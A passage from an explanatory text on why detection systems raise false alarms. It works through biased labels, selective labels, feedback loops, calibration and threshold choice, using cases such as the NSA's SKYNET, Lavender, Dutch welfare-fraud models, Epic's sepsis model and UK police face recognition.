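|---|---|---:|---:|
| Seven known couriers | Distance from average | 20% | 1/18,000 |
| Seven known couriers | Random forest | 0.18% | 1/9.9 |
| Known couriers and numbers from reports | Random forest | 0.008% | 1/14 |

A false alarm rate of 0.008% across 55 million phones would still produce about 4,400 false alerts. The detector flags only half of the couriers at that threshold, so most alerts would be false unless Pakistan had more than 8,800 couriers.

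The rates are very uncertain. If a detector finds four of seven couriers, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would find among all couriers runs from about 18% to 90%. That calculation assumes the seven were a random sample, but the NSA knew about them because some earlier method had identified them. Couriers who had escaped notice may have used their phones differently. The seven pairs may also have belonged to fewer than seven people, or to people who worked together. If so, each held-back phone would resemble the training examples more closely than an unknown courier's phone would.

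The extra labels are even less reliable. A phone number can appear in a report about couriers because it belongs to a courier's cousin or to somebody a courier once called. The analysts also kept only the numbers with unusual travel patterns, so they selected their new examples partly by the behaviour that the detector was supposed to recognise. Adding these examples cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of more than 20 but made the mean reciprocal rank slightly worse.

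The analysts then ran the detector on all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with an average of 0.64 expected in a random 500. The slides present this as a sign that the program was "on the right track". But those phones were under surveillance because of earlier suspicions, which may have had nothing to do with couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The result suggests that the detector found people who interested the NSA, a much broader group than al-Qaeda's couriers.

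The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was one that the NSA attributed to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides describe him as a member of al-Qaeda and also note his employer. Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, and his work required contacts and journeys that could look like a courier's.

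A coverage gap may have contributed to his score. A sample of 100,000 phones out of 55 million contains one phone in 550. If 500 journalists, traders and aid workers in Pakistan travelled and made calls as Zaidan did, the harmless examples would include about one of them, which would have given the detector almost no evidence that such people were harmless.

Zaidan already had a number in a US database of terrorism suspects, so the accusation did not start with SKYNET. The slides give no evidence for that designation. A high score could seem to confirm the earlier suspicion even if both resulted from the same contacts.

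Whether SKYNET's output led to drone strikes is disputed. In 2016, Ars Technica suggested that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people, and the data scientist Patrick Ball criticised its training method. Martin Robbins questioned in the Guardian whether anyone had used its output to choose targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone, and more likely that analysts and commanders used such analysis as one of several sources. A second NSA presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* document on cloud-based analytics, is consistent with this view, since it lists the courier models among several tools and analyst triage as a separate step.

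Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in 2018. He had not alleged that any strike had targeted someone on the SKYNET list, and the court called the link "mere speculation". The judge ruled on his written allegations before either side had produced evidence, so the decision leaves open whether SKYNET played a part in any strike.

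### A category that is too broad

Developers can get more examples by widening the definition of the target, but the detector then learns the wider definition. This may have happened with Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system marked people as suspected militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, it scored people from 1 to 100, and its training data included civil defence workers. GZERO Media quotes a source who worked with the team that trained Lavender and said some of the data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff "aren't considered militants".

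Suppose a training set has 1,000 people labelled "operative", including 300 civil defence workers, and 9,000 people labelled "civilian", including 20 civil defence workers. Of the 320 civil defence workers, 94% are labelled "operative". Training would push the model's score towards 94% for all of them and for anyone else with similar contacts and movements. This could happen without any mistakes by the annotators if the definition of "operative" covered everyone on the payroll of a Hamas-run institution.

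The Lieber Institute notes that civilians can coincidentally match Lavender's reported inputs, such as communication patterns, nicknames and phones previously associated with militants. It adds that the definition of "Hamas operative" shifted.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites +972's claim that the army tolerated a misidentification rate of about 10%. Even if that figure is accurate, its meaning depends on how the checkers defined an operative. If, for example, they reviewed 1,000 marked people and accepted 900 as operatives, 200 of whom were civil servants, precision would be 90% under a definition that included civil servants and 70% under one that excluded them. A check that uses the same definition as the training labels can't show that the definition is too broad.

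In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied the central claim, saying that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said the system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. An army spokesman added that the database was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. UPI (2024) found this distinction unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target.

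The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) interprets Lavender as a classifier that finds people with certain attributes and adds their profiles to a layer that analysts can view, which one person might call a database and another an AI system. But the accounts still disagree about whether software predicts who is a militant. The claim that broad labels led to false identifications is plausible, but the evidence for it is anonymous testimony from officers, which Fortune could not verify. Outsiders can't test the claim without the training data or the records of the accuracy check.

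### Past investigations as evidence of fraud

More is known about a welfare-fraud model in the Dutch city of Rotterdam, because journalists obtained the model, and Lighthouse Reports and Wired published an analysis of it in 2023. The city used it for several years to rank welfare recipients for investigation, and suspended it in 2021. The model was trained on people the city had already investigated, labelled by whether investigators had found a breach of the rules. Deliberate fraud and an honest mistake on a form could get the same label.

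The journalists varied the attributes of invented recipients and observed how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could raise it. This test is direct evidence of which attributes the model used, and much stronger evidence than individual complaints. But it does not show how much of the pattern came from biased investigations and how much from real differences in how often people broke the rules.

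Records of past investigations don't show outcomes for people whom nobody investigated, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 1,000 welfare recipients, and 100 in each have broken a rule. Investigators check 300 people at random in North and find 30 breaches. They check 50 at random in South and find five. If the developers label everyone else "harmless", the recorded rate is 3% in North and 0.5% in South. A model trained on these labels would rate people in North as six times as risky, although the true rate is 10% in both.

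The developers could avoid this by training only on the people investigators had checked, since those people were chosen at random and the rate among them is 10% in both neighbourhoods. This solution depends on the random selection. Suppose that in South investigators check only people they have received tip-offs about, and 25 of the 50 have broken a rule. If the training data do not record the tip-offs, the model learns a rate of 50% for South. It then gives harmless people there a high score because of tip-offs about other people.

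Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail decisions as a main example. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only if a judge releases them. Judges may also respond to things missing from the data, such as a defendant's behaviour in court, so released defendants may differ from jailed ones even when their recorded attributes are identical.

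The researchers proposed a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with human judges without guessing the missing outcomes. For example, one judge might release 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge 70 of 100. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the researcher removes the 20 riskiest. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are known, so the researcher can compare their failure rate with that of the 70 the stricter judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 fail, it has made better choices at the same release rate.

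The comparison is fair only if the court assigns similar defendants to both judges, ideally at random. It also can't assess an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does. For welfare investigations, the equivalent would start with the office that investigates the most people. Contraction can show whether a model is better than the existing decisions, but it doesn't supply labels for people whom no office has investigated.

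Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The developers used fewer attributes than Rotterdam had and tested the model for bias before using it. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers then reweighted the training examples, which reduced the difference in their tests.

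In a 2023 pilot on real applications, the bias changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Selective labels could explain why the benefit of reweighting did not carry over to the pilot. Smart Check's labels also came from past investigations, so the developers could balance the errors only among people whom the city had chosen to investigate. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from them in ways that the data did not record. However, the pilot was short, and chance or a change in the mix of applicants could also have contributed, so the results do not establish the cause.

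### When patrols follow the records

A detector can also influence its own future labels. If a city investigates only the people its model ranks highest, the next training set will contain only the outcomes of those investigations. Ensign and colleagues studied one such feedback loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), using mathematical models and simulations of police patrols.

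Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and a patrol finds exactly one crime wherever it goes. By chance, the police have recorded 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Each day they send one patrol, choosing each district with probability equal to its share of the records. Ensign and colleagues model this process as drawing a ball at random from an urn of coloured balls, then returning it with another of the same colour.

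On the first day, the patrol has a 60% chance of going to A, so A's expected share of the records afterwards is

$$0.6\times\frac{61}{101}+0.4\times\frac{60}{101}=0.6.$$

The calculation gives the same result on every later day. After 100 days, the police can expect about 120 records in A and 80 in B. The gap doubles from 20 to 40 even though the districts have equal crime, and the larger dataset seems to confirm the original difference. In any one run, A's share drifts up or down before settling at a level that depends largely on luck in the early days. If both districts start with a single record, every final split is equally likely.

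The result is worse if the patrol always goes to the district with more records. It then never visits B, and after 100 days A has 160 records while B still has 40. If A has even slightly more crime than B, allocating patrols in proportion to the records also eventually sends almost all of them to A. A detector that uses these records to score individuals will then raise more false alarms on residents of A than on equally harmless residents of B.

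The correction proposed by Ensign and colleagues is to leave some discoveries out of the data used to allocate patrols. If *p* is A's share of the records, a crime found in A enters the data with probability 1 − *p*, and a crime found in B enters with probability *p*. Let λ<sub>A</sub> and λ<sub>B</sub> be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each district. The expected additions per day are then

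$$\text{A: }p(1-p)\lambda_A,\qquad \text{B: }(1-p)p\lambda_B.$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both districts, so new records accumulate in the ratio λ<sub>A</sub> to λ<sub>B</sub>, however often the police visit each one. In the example, the police at first keep 40% of the discoveries in A and 60% in B, which adds about 24 records for each district over 100 days. A's expected share falls from 60% to about 57% after 100 days and about 52% after 1,000. The police can still pursue the crimes they leave out of the data.

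This correction relies on several assumptions:

- The developers must know the probability of each visit, and that probability must not be zero. No weighting can recover information about a district that patrols never enter.
- Patrols must be equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers search people more aggressively in A, λ<sub>A</sub> will be higher even if the true crime rates are equal.
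- The crime rates must stay roughly constant. Patrols that deter crime, or move it elsewhere, change the quantity that the records are meant to measure.

Residents' reports of crime depend less on where the police go than the crimes police discover themselves. Ensign and colleagues found that including these reports weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it unless the police also correct for the crimes they discover. Residents' reports can also be biased, since people in some districts may be less willing to call the police.

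### Getting better labels

Random audits are the most reliable way to learn about people whom earlier decisions left out. Investigators choose some people regardless of their scores and record the outcomes. In the welfare example, investigators who checked 100 random people in South would find about ten breaches, which would show that the model's rate of 50% was far too high. An auditor can also use random checks to compare false-alarm rates between groups without relying on who was suspected in the past.

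Random investigations mainly burden harmless people. If 10% of people had done something wrong, about 900 of 1,000 random investigations would be of innocent people. They also reveal almost nothing about very rare targets. If one phone in 100,000 belonged to a courier, 1,000 random investigations would have about a 99% chance of finding none.

A compromise is to audit people with high scores more often while giving everyone else a small, known chance of selection. The analyst then weights each result by 1 divided by the person's chance of selection, so someone with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 people. This corrects for the uneven selection, but a single breach among the low scorers can change the estimate a lot. Random audits also don't change how investigators define a breach, so those who record honest mistakes as breaches will still do so.

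Independent outcome measures come from a source that the earlier decisions did not influence. For example, a survey of residents about whether they have been victims of crime does not depend on where police patrolled. Developers can use it to correct the estimated crime rates of two districts, but not to determine which individuals to label as offenders.

SKYNET's analysts had no such check when they compared their results with the list of existing surveillance targets. In Zaidan's case, evidence did emerge from outside the NSA's records. The Intercept reports that files from bin Laden's compound suggest al-Qaeda members viewed him as a journalist they were comfortable dealing with. The files don't settle every question about him, but they are better evidence than another score based on his phone calls. Such evidence probably exists for few of the other 499 phones at the top of SKYNET's list.

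Relabelling by experts works best when the errors come from how a category was defined. In the invented militant data, experts could label all 300 civil defence workers "civilian", which would cut the share of that group labelled "operative" from 94% to zero. Welfare specialists could separate deliberate fraud from mistakes. They would need the original evidence, such as the forms and correspondence, because a file that contains only the investigator's verdict gives them no basis for a different label. It would also help to hide the old label and the model's score until they had reached their own conclusion.

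Automated label cleaning is a poor substitute, because a model trained on the broad category will reproduce most of that category's labels, as with the toy guns. Even careful experts can relabel only the people in the files. In the tip-off example, they could review all 50 investigations in South and confirm every verdict, and the model would still have a rate of 50%.

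## Calibration data and the choice of threshold

A detector trained on good examples with correct labels can still raise too many false alarms if its developers misread its scores or set the threshold badly. Developers use the labelled examples in a calibration set to convert scores into probabilities and to choose the threshold. If those examples differ from the cases the detector processes in use, the probabilities can be wrong, and a threshold that looked safe can produce far more alerts than expected.

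### Comparing confidence with results

To check a detector's confidence, developers sort the calibration examples into bins by score and count how many in each bin are real targets. The table shows invented results for a gun detector on 1,000 clips.

| Confidence in "gun" | Clips | Average confidence | Share with a gun | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–20% | 600 | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| 20–40% | 100 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
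| 40–60% | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 60–80% | 100 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 80–100% | 100 | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

A reliability diagram plots the fourth column against the third. For a perfectly calibrated detector the points lie on the diagonal. Here they fall below it, so the detector is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps, weighted by the number of clips in each bin:

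$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|g_b-c_b|,$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of clips in bin *b*, *g<sub>b</sub>* the share with a gun and *c<sub>b</sub>* the average confidence. In the example this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (10 + 20 + 25 + 25) = 8.6 percentage points.

A low ECE can hide a serious problem with false alarms. If the developers add 9,000 clips of empty corridors, all correctly scored at 0%, the ECE drops to 0.86 points. At a threshold of 80%, the detector still raises 100 alerts and 30 of them are still false, although their average confidence of 95% implies only five.

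Errors within a bin can also cancel out. Suppose 100 clips score 90%, half of them from a school entrance and half from the music room. If every entrance clip shows a gun but only 80% of the music-room clips do, then 90% of all the clips in the bin show a gun, and the bin's gap is zero.

### Correcting the scores

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the image networks of the time were much more overconfident than a simpler network from the 1990s. One reason is that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by making all its raw scores larger, which raises its confidence without correcting any mistakes.

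Guo and colleagues' remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the raw score *s* by a constant *T*, so the confidence becomes σ(*s*/*T*) instead of σ(*s*), where σ is the logistic function. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on the calibration set. A value above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this one number often worked as well as more complicated corrections.

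Temperature scaling can't repair every detector. In the invented example, a temperature of 3.5 would lower the 95% answers to 70%, which is correct. But a confidence of 50% corresponds to a raw score of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero, so the 50% answers would stay at 50% even though only 30% of those clips show a gun. Platt scaling, an older method, also shifts the scores, using σ(*as* + *b*). With *a* = 0.58 and *b* = −0.85, the five average confidences become 7%, 21%, 30%, 41% and 70%, close to the true shares.

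Neither method changes the order of the clips as long as *T* and *a* are positive, so a harmless clip that scored higher than a clip of a real gun still does. Calibration therefore reduces false alarms only if the developers state the threshold as a probability and keep it at the same value. At a threshold of 80%, the recalibrated detector would no longer raise alerts for clips that used to score 95%, including clips of real guns.

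### Weighing the two errors

If the probabilities are right, the costs of the two errors determine the best threshold. Let *C*<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss. For an input with probability *p* of being a target, raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>F</sub>, and staying silent has an expected cost of *pC*<sub>M</sub>. An alert is the cheaper choice when

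$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. This is the reasoning behind a deliberately sensitive gun detector.

A low threshold is very sensitive to calibration errors. Suppose the detector reports 5% for each of 100 clips when the true figure is 1%. Alerting on all of them would prevent one miss, worth 19 units, but cause 99 false alarms, worth 99 units. The system would then do worse than if it raised no alerts, even though the developer followed the formula.

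The harm caused by errors is often harder to establish than their probability. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people. A police force benefits from an extra lead, while an innocent person bears most of the harm if the lead is wrong.

### When conditions change

Calibration describes how a model's scores relate to outcomes in one dataset. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested how well it holds on other data. They trained networks on ordinary data, then tested them on data they had altered by increasing amounts, for example by blurring images or adding noise. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered test images, but the confidence scores became less reliable as the alterations grew stronger. Ensembles of several networks deteriorated less.

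The Air Force program that was 90% confident and 25% accurate with a new sensor probably had the same problem. A temperature fitted to images from the old sensor would have corrected the scores for that sensor, but not necessarily for the new one. Labelled images from the new sensor could have shown the error, but an operator who lacks training images of a new situation usually lacks calibration images of it too.

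Conformal prediction offers a formal guarantee without requiring the confidences to be right. Its usual form produces a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time. A version for alarms compares a new clip with *n* harmless calibration clips and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+k}{n+1},$$

where *k* is the number of those clips that score at least as high as the new one. The system raises an alert only if *p* is no more than a chosen limit α. With 999 harmless clips and α = 1%, the new clip must rank among the top 10 of the 1,000.

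The guarantee holds because a new harmless clip from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top 10. This is true however poor the network is. A network that scored clips at random would also raise false alarms on 1% of harmless clips, but it would detect only 1% of guns.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new clip and the calibration clips would be equally probable in any order. This condition fails when the new clip and the calibration clips come from different schools, or when 999 frames from one afternoon are followed by a frame from a rainy evening.

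The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 harmless clips and a limit of 1%, a clip must score higher than all of them to trigger an alert. There is about a 5% chance that the highest score in the calibration set is so low that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 3%.

The guarantee also does not apply to each group separately. An overall false-alarm rate of 1% could be 0.1% for nine-tenths of the people on camera and 9.1% for the remaining tenth. Developers can set a separate limit for each group, but they need enough harmless examples from every group and must know which group a new case belongs to.

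### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with clinical criteria for sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The study used a threshold score of 6, which is within the range that Epic recommended.

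| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised a false alarm in 17% of the stays without sepsis. Its precision was 12%, or about seven false alarms for every correct one. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and Wong and colleagues also judged the calibration poor.

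Many of the correct alerts were probably of little use because doctors had already begun treatment. Of the patients the model flagged correctly, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, and the hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic objected that the researchers had not done the analysis and tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. That is a fair point about the numbers of alerts and misses, which depend on the threshold, but it doesn't explain the AUROC. Moving the threshold or recalibrating the scores leaves patients in the same order, so at Michigan either adjustment would only have exchanged false alarms for misses.

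Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. The model may also have relied on signs of treatment, much as the pneumothorax detector relied on chest drains. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The Epic model ranked patients well when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but did little better than chance when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis.

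Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model's performance also varied across nine hospitals in one network, and was worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more illnesses besides it. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but staff who had planned for the earlier number had many more to check.

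Epic overhauled the model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022) reports that the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own patients. These changes address the main criticisms. But with local training, two hospitals using the new version may have models with different weights, so a good result at one is weak evidence about the other. The Michigan figures don't describe the new version.

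### Why one threshold treats groups differently

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to give the pair a similarity score. Two photographs of the same person should get a high score, and photographs of different people a low one. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold.

A single threshold gives every group the same rate of false matches only if scores for pairs of different people (non-match scores) follow the same distribution in every group. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and a standard deviation of 1 in both.

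| Threshold | False matches, group A | False matches, group B | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.1 | 1.8% | 13.6% | 8 |
| 3.1 | 0.10% | 1.8% | 18 |
| 4.1 | 0.002% | 0.10% | 47 |

A higher threshold reduces false matches for everyone, but it increases the ratio between the groups' false match rates because the tail of a bell curve falls proportionally faster the further out it goes. A claim that one group has 50 times as many false matches as another therefore means little without the threshold and the actual rates.

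The operator could use a threshold of 3.1 for group A and 4.1 for group B, which would give both groups a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The software would then have to classify people by group, and it would miss a larger share of genuine matches in group B. If scores for genuine matches averaged 6 in both groups with the same spread, it would find 99.8% of them in group A and 97.1% in group B.

### The test of the UK police database

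British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns the most similar photographs. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

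The software is version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested it for the government and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. They added these to about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or white).

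In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of them. In 3,914 other searches, the testers left the volunteer's photograph out of the database, so any result above the threshold was a false match. The table shows the percentage of searches that returned the right person and the percentage that returned a false match.

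| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right person returned | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False match, all | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| False match, white | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| False match, Asian | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| False match, Black | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| False match, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
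| False match, Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |

The results resemble the bell-curve example. The false-match rate for Black volunteers was about four times the rate for white volunteers at a threshold of 0.70, ten times at 0.75 and more than 100 times at 0.80. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the rates at 0.70 and 0.75 correspond to curves about 1.2 standard deviations apart.

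The ratio at 0.80 is very uncertain because the rate for white volunteers, 0.04%, has a standard error of 0.04%, which is what a single false match would produce. The existence of a gap is much more certain than its size, since chance alone would produce one this large in fewer than one test in 1,000. The rate at 0.80 also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

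A false match mainly affects someone whose photograph is in the database, because that person can become a suspect. The wrong candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the submitted image, so who is affected also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the effect if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people recently arrested. Black women would make up about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men would make up 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the wrong candidates.

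These rates do not apply directly to police work. The test photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas an image from a street camera may be blurred or taken from above. The testers note that image quality can change the scores for both matches and non-matches, so the threshold may need to be adjusted.

The size of the database also matters, because each additional photograph is another chance of a false match. As long as false matches are rare, a database with ten times as many photographs produces about ten times as many false matches. The national database is more than 100 times the size of the test database. If it had the same mix of photographs, a threshold of 0.85 would give a false match in roughly one search in five, rather than one in 500.

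But the mix is probably different. If the national database resembled recent arrests, it would contain about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. Both groups would then have more frequent false matches than in the test, and the ratio between the two groups' rates could be smaller.

### A higher threshold, then a lower one

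The National Physical Laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to a written answer by the policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Internal documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey, and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, show that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council, which coordinates the forces, reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

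Accounts of the dates differ slightly. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the threshold was lowered again the month after it was raised. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, inspectors later found that the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again the same month.

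At 25,000 searches a month, the change would have reduced the number with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Nobody has published how many of the lost candidates were the right person. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated all the false matches and lost only about 7% of the correct ones. If police images had given similar results, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. But correct matches also get lower scores when the images are poor, so the forces may have lost many useful leads. The council's documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

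To settle the question, forces would need to record what happened to each candidate, and many do not. Without these records, neither the forces nor their critics can put numbers into the cost formula. Biometric Update reports that the police inspectorate found forces could not clearly show that these searches had improved their performance. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

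The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use in December 2025. The Home Office wrote in its summary that, at the operational setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches. In the published table, that was true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups were large, so the threshold in use may have been in that range.

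The Home Office relies on a trained operator and an investigator to catch the errors, and both must check a candidate before police act. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said the technology had entered police work "without adequate safeguards in place". The ICO, the data protection regulator, had regular contact with the Home Office and the police but heard about the bias only shortly before publication, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

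### The vendor's reply and the role of training data

Cognitec replied that the police were using old software. Version 5.5 dates from 2020, and the current version is 5.9. The company told Biometric Update that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) give this claim some support. Between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 submissions, the false-match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. However, version 5.9, which the company describes as a further improvement, uses a different algorithm from the 2024 submission. A lower rate for one group also doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because the rates for other groups may have fallen just as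 much.

The laboratory tested the software's output but did not examine its training data, so its results can't show why the scores differ. One plausible cause is that the training photographs included too few people from some groups. A network trained on few photographs of Black women may produce similar lists of numbers for two different Black women, just as the network trained without dogs placed dogs among cats.

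The best-known evidence comes from NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which compared algorithms from many developers. Most produced more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones, but several algorithms developed in China did not. The researchers suggested that more diverse training data might reduce the differences. Chinese developers probably train on more East Asian faces, which would explain the result. But NIST could not inspect the training data, and the developers differed in other ways too. Testing this explanation would require training the same network on different mixtures of faces.

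### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and nearly the same database. The lowest score for a genuine match was 3,981, and the highest for a non-match was 3,051. At any threshold between these scores, the algorithm found every volunteer and produced no false matches, so error rates did not differ between groups.

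At lower thresholds the new algorithm also made errors, but they were spread more evenly across ethnic groups. At a setting that gave false matches in 2.0% of all searches, the rate was 1.5% for white volunteers and 2.4% for both Asian and Black volunteers. At a similar overall rate of 2.7%, the old algorithm's rates were 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. When the testers lowered the threshold until the overall rate reached 5%, the new algorithm's rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. At that setting, the differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant, but the difference by age was.

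The perfect result may not hold in police use. The testers identified the safe range of thresholds from the same photographs on which they reported perfect performance. Even with no false matches among 401 people, the true share of people who would get one could be as high as about 0.7%. A database of 19 million photographs will also contain closer look-alikes than one of 180,000, and poor images will lower the scores of genuine matches, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could shrink or disappear. To choose a threshold, the police would need images from real investigations in which they had established the person's identity by other means.

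### Borrowed thresholds on live cameras

Essex Police took a threshold from the wrong test. They use live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, and said they would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, that figure came from a test of NEC's software, but Essex used a system from Corsight. Similarity scores have no common unit, so 0.6 on one system can't be compared with 0.6 on another.

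The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a later, separate test of Corsight's software, in which volunteers walked past police cameras in London. At a threshold of 55 and with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the list and would raise a false alert for about one in 5,700 passers-by who were not on it. The testers scaled this false-alert rate down from results with a list of 180,000. Only three volunteers had false alerts against that larger list, too few to compare groups.

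At a threshold of 50, the differences in false alerts by sex and ethnicity became statistically significant. With 18,000 photographs, the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 people, above the level police guidance recommends for most deployments. The testers therefore considered the system equitable at 55 but not at 50.

The same threshold also gave different results in different places. At 55, the system recognised 93% of listed volunteers on one day at Piccadilly Circus and 84% on another in Oxford Street. Biometric Update reports that in an earlier trial by Essex Police with paid actors, also at 55, it recognised only 50.7%, though incorrect identifications were extremely rare. Differences in cameras, light, watchlist photographs or software version could have contributed.

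### What the police use now

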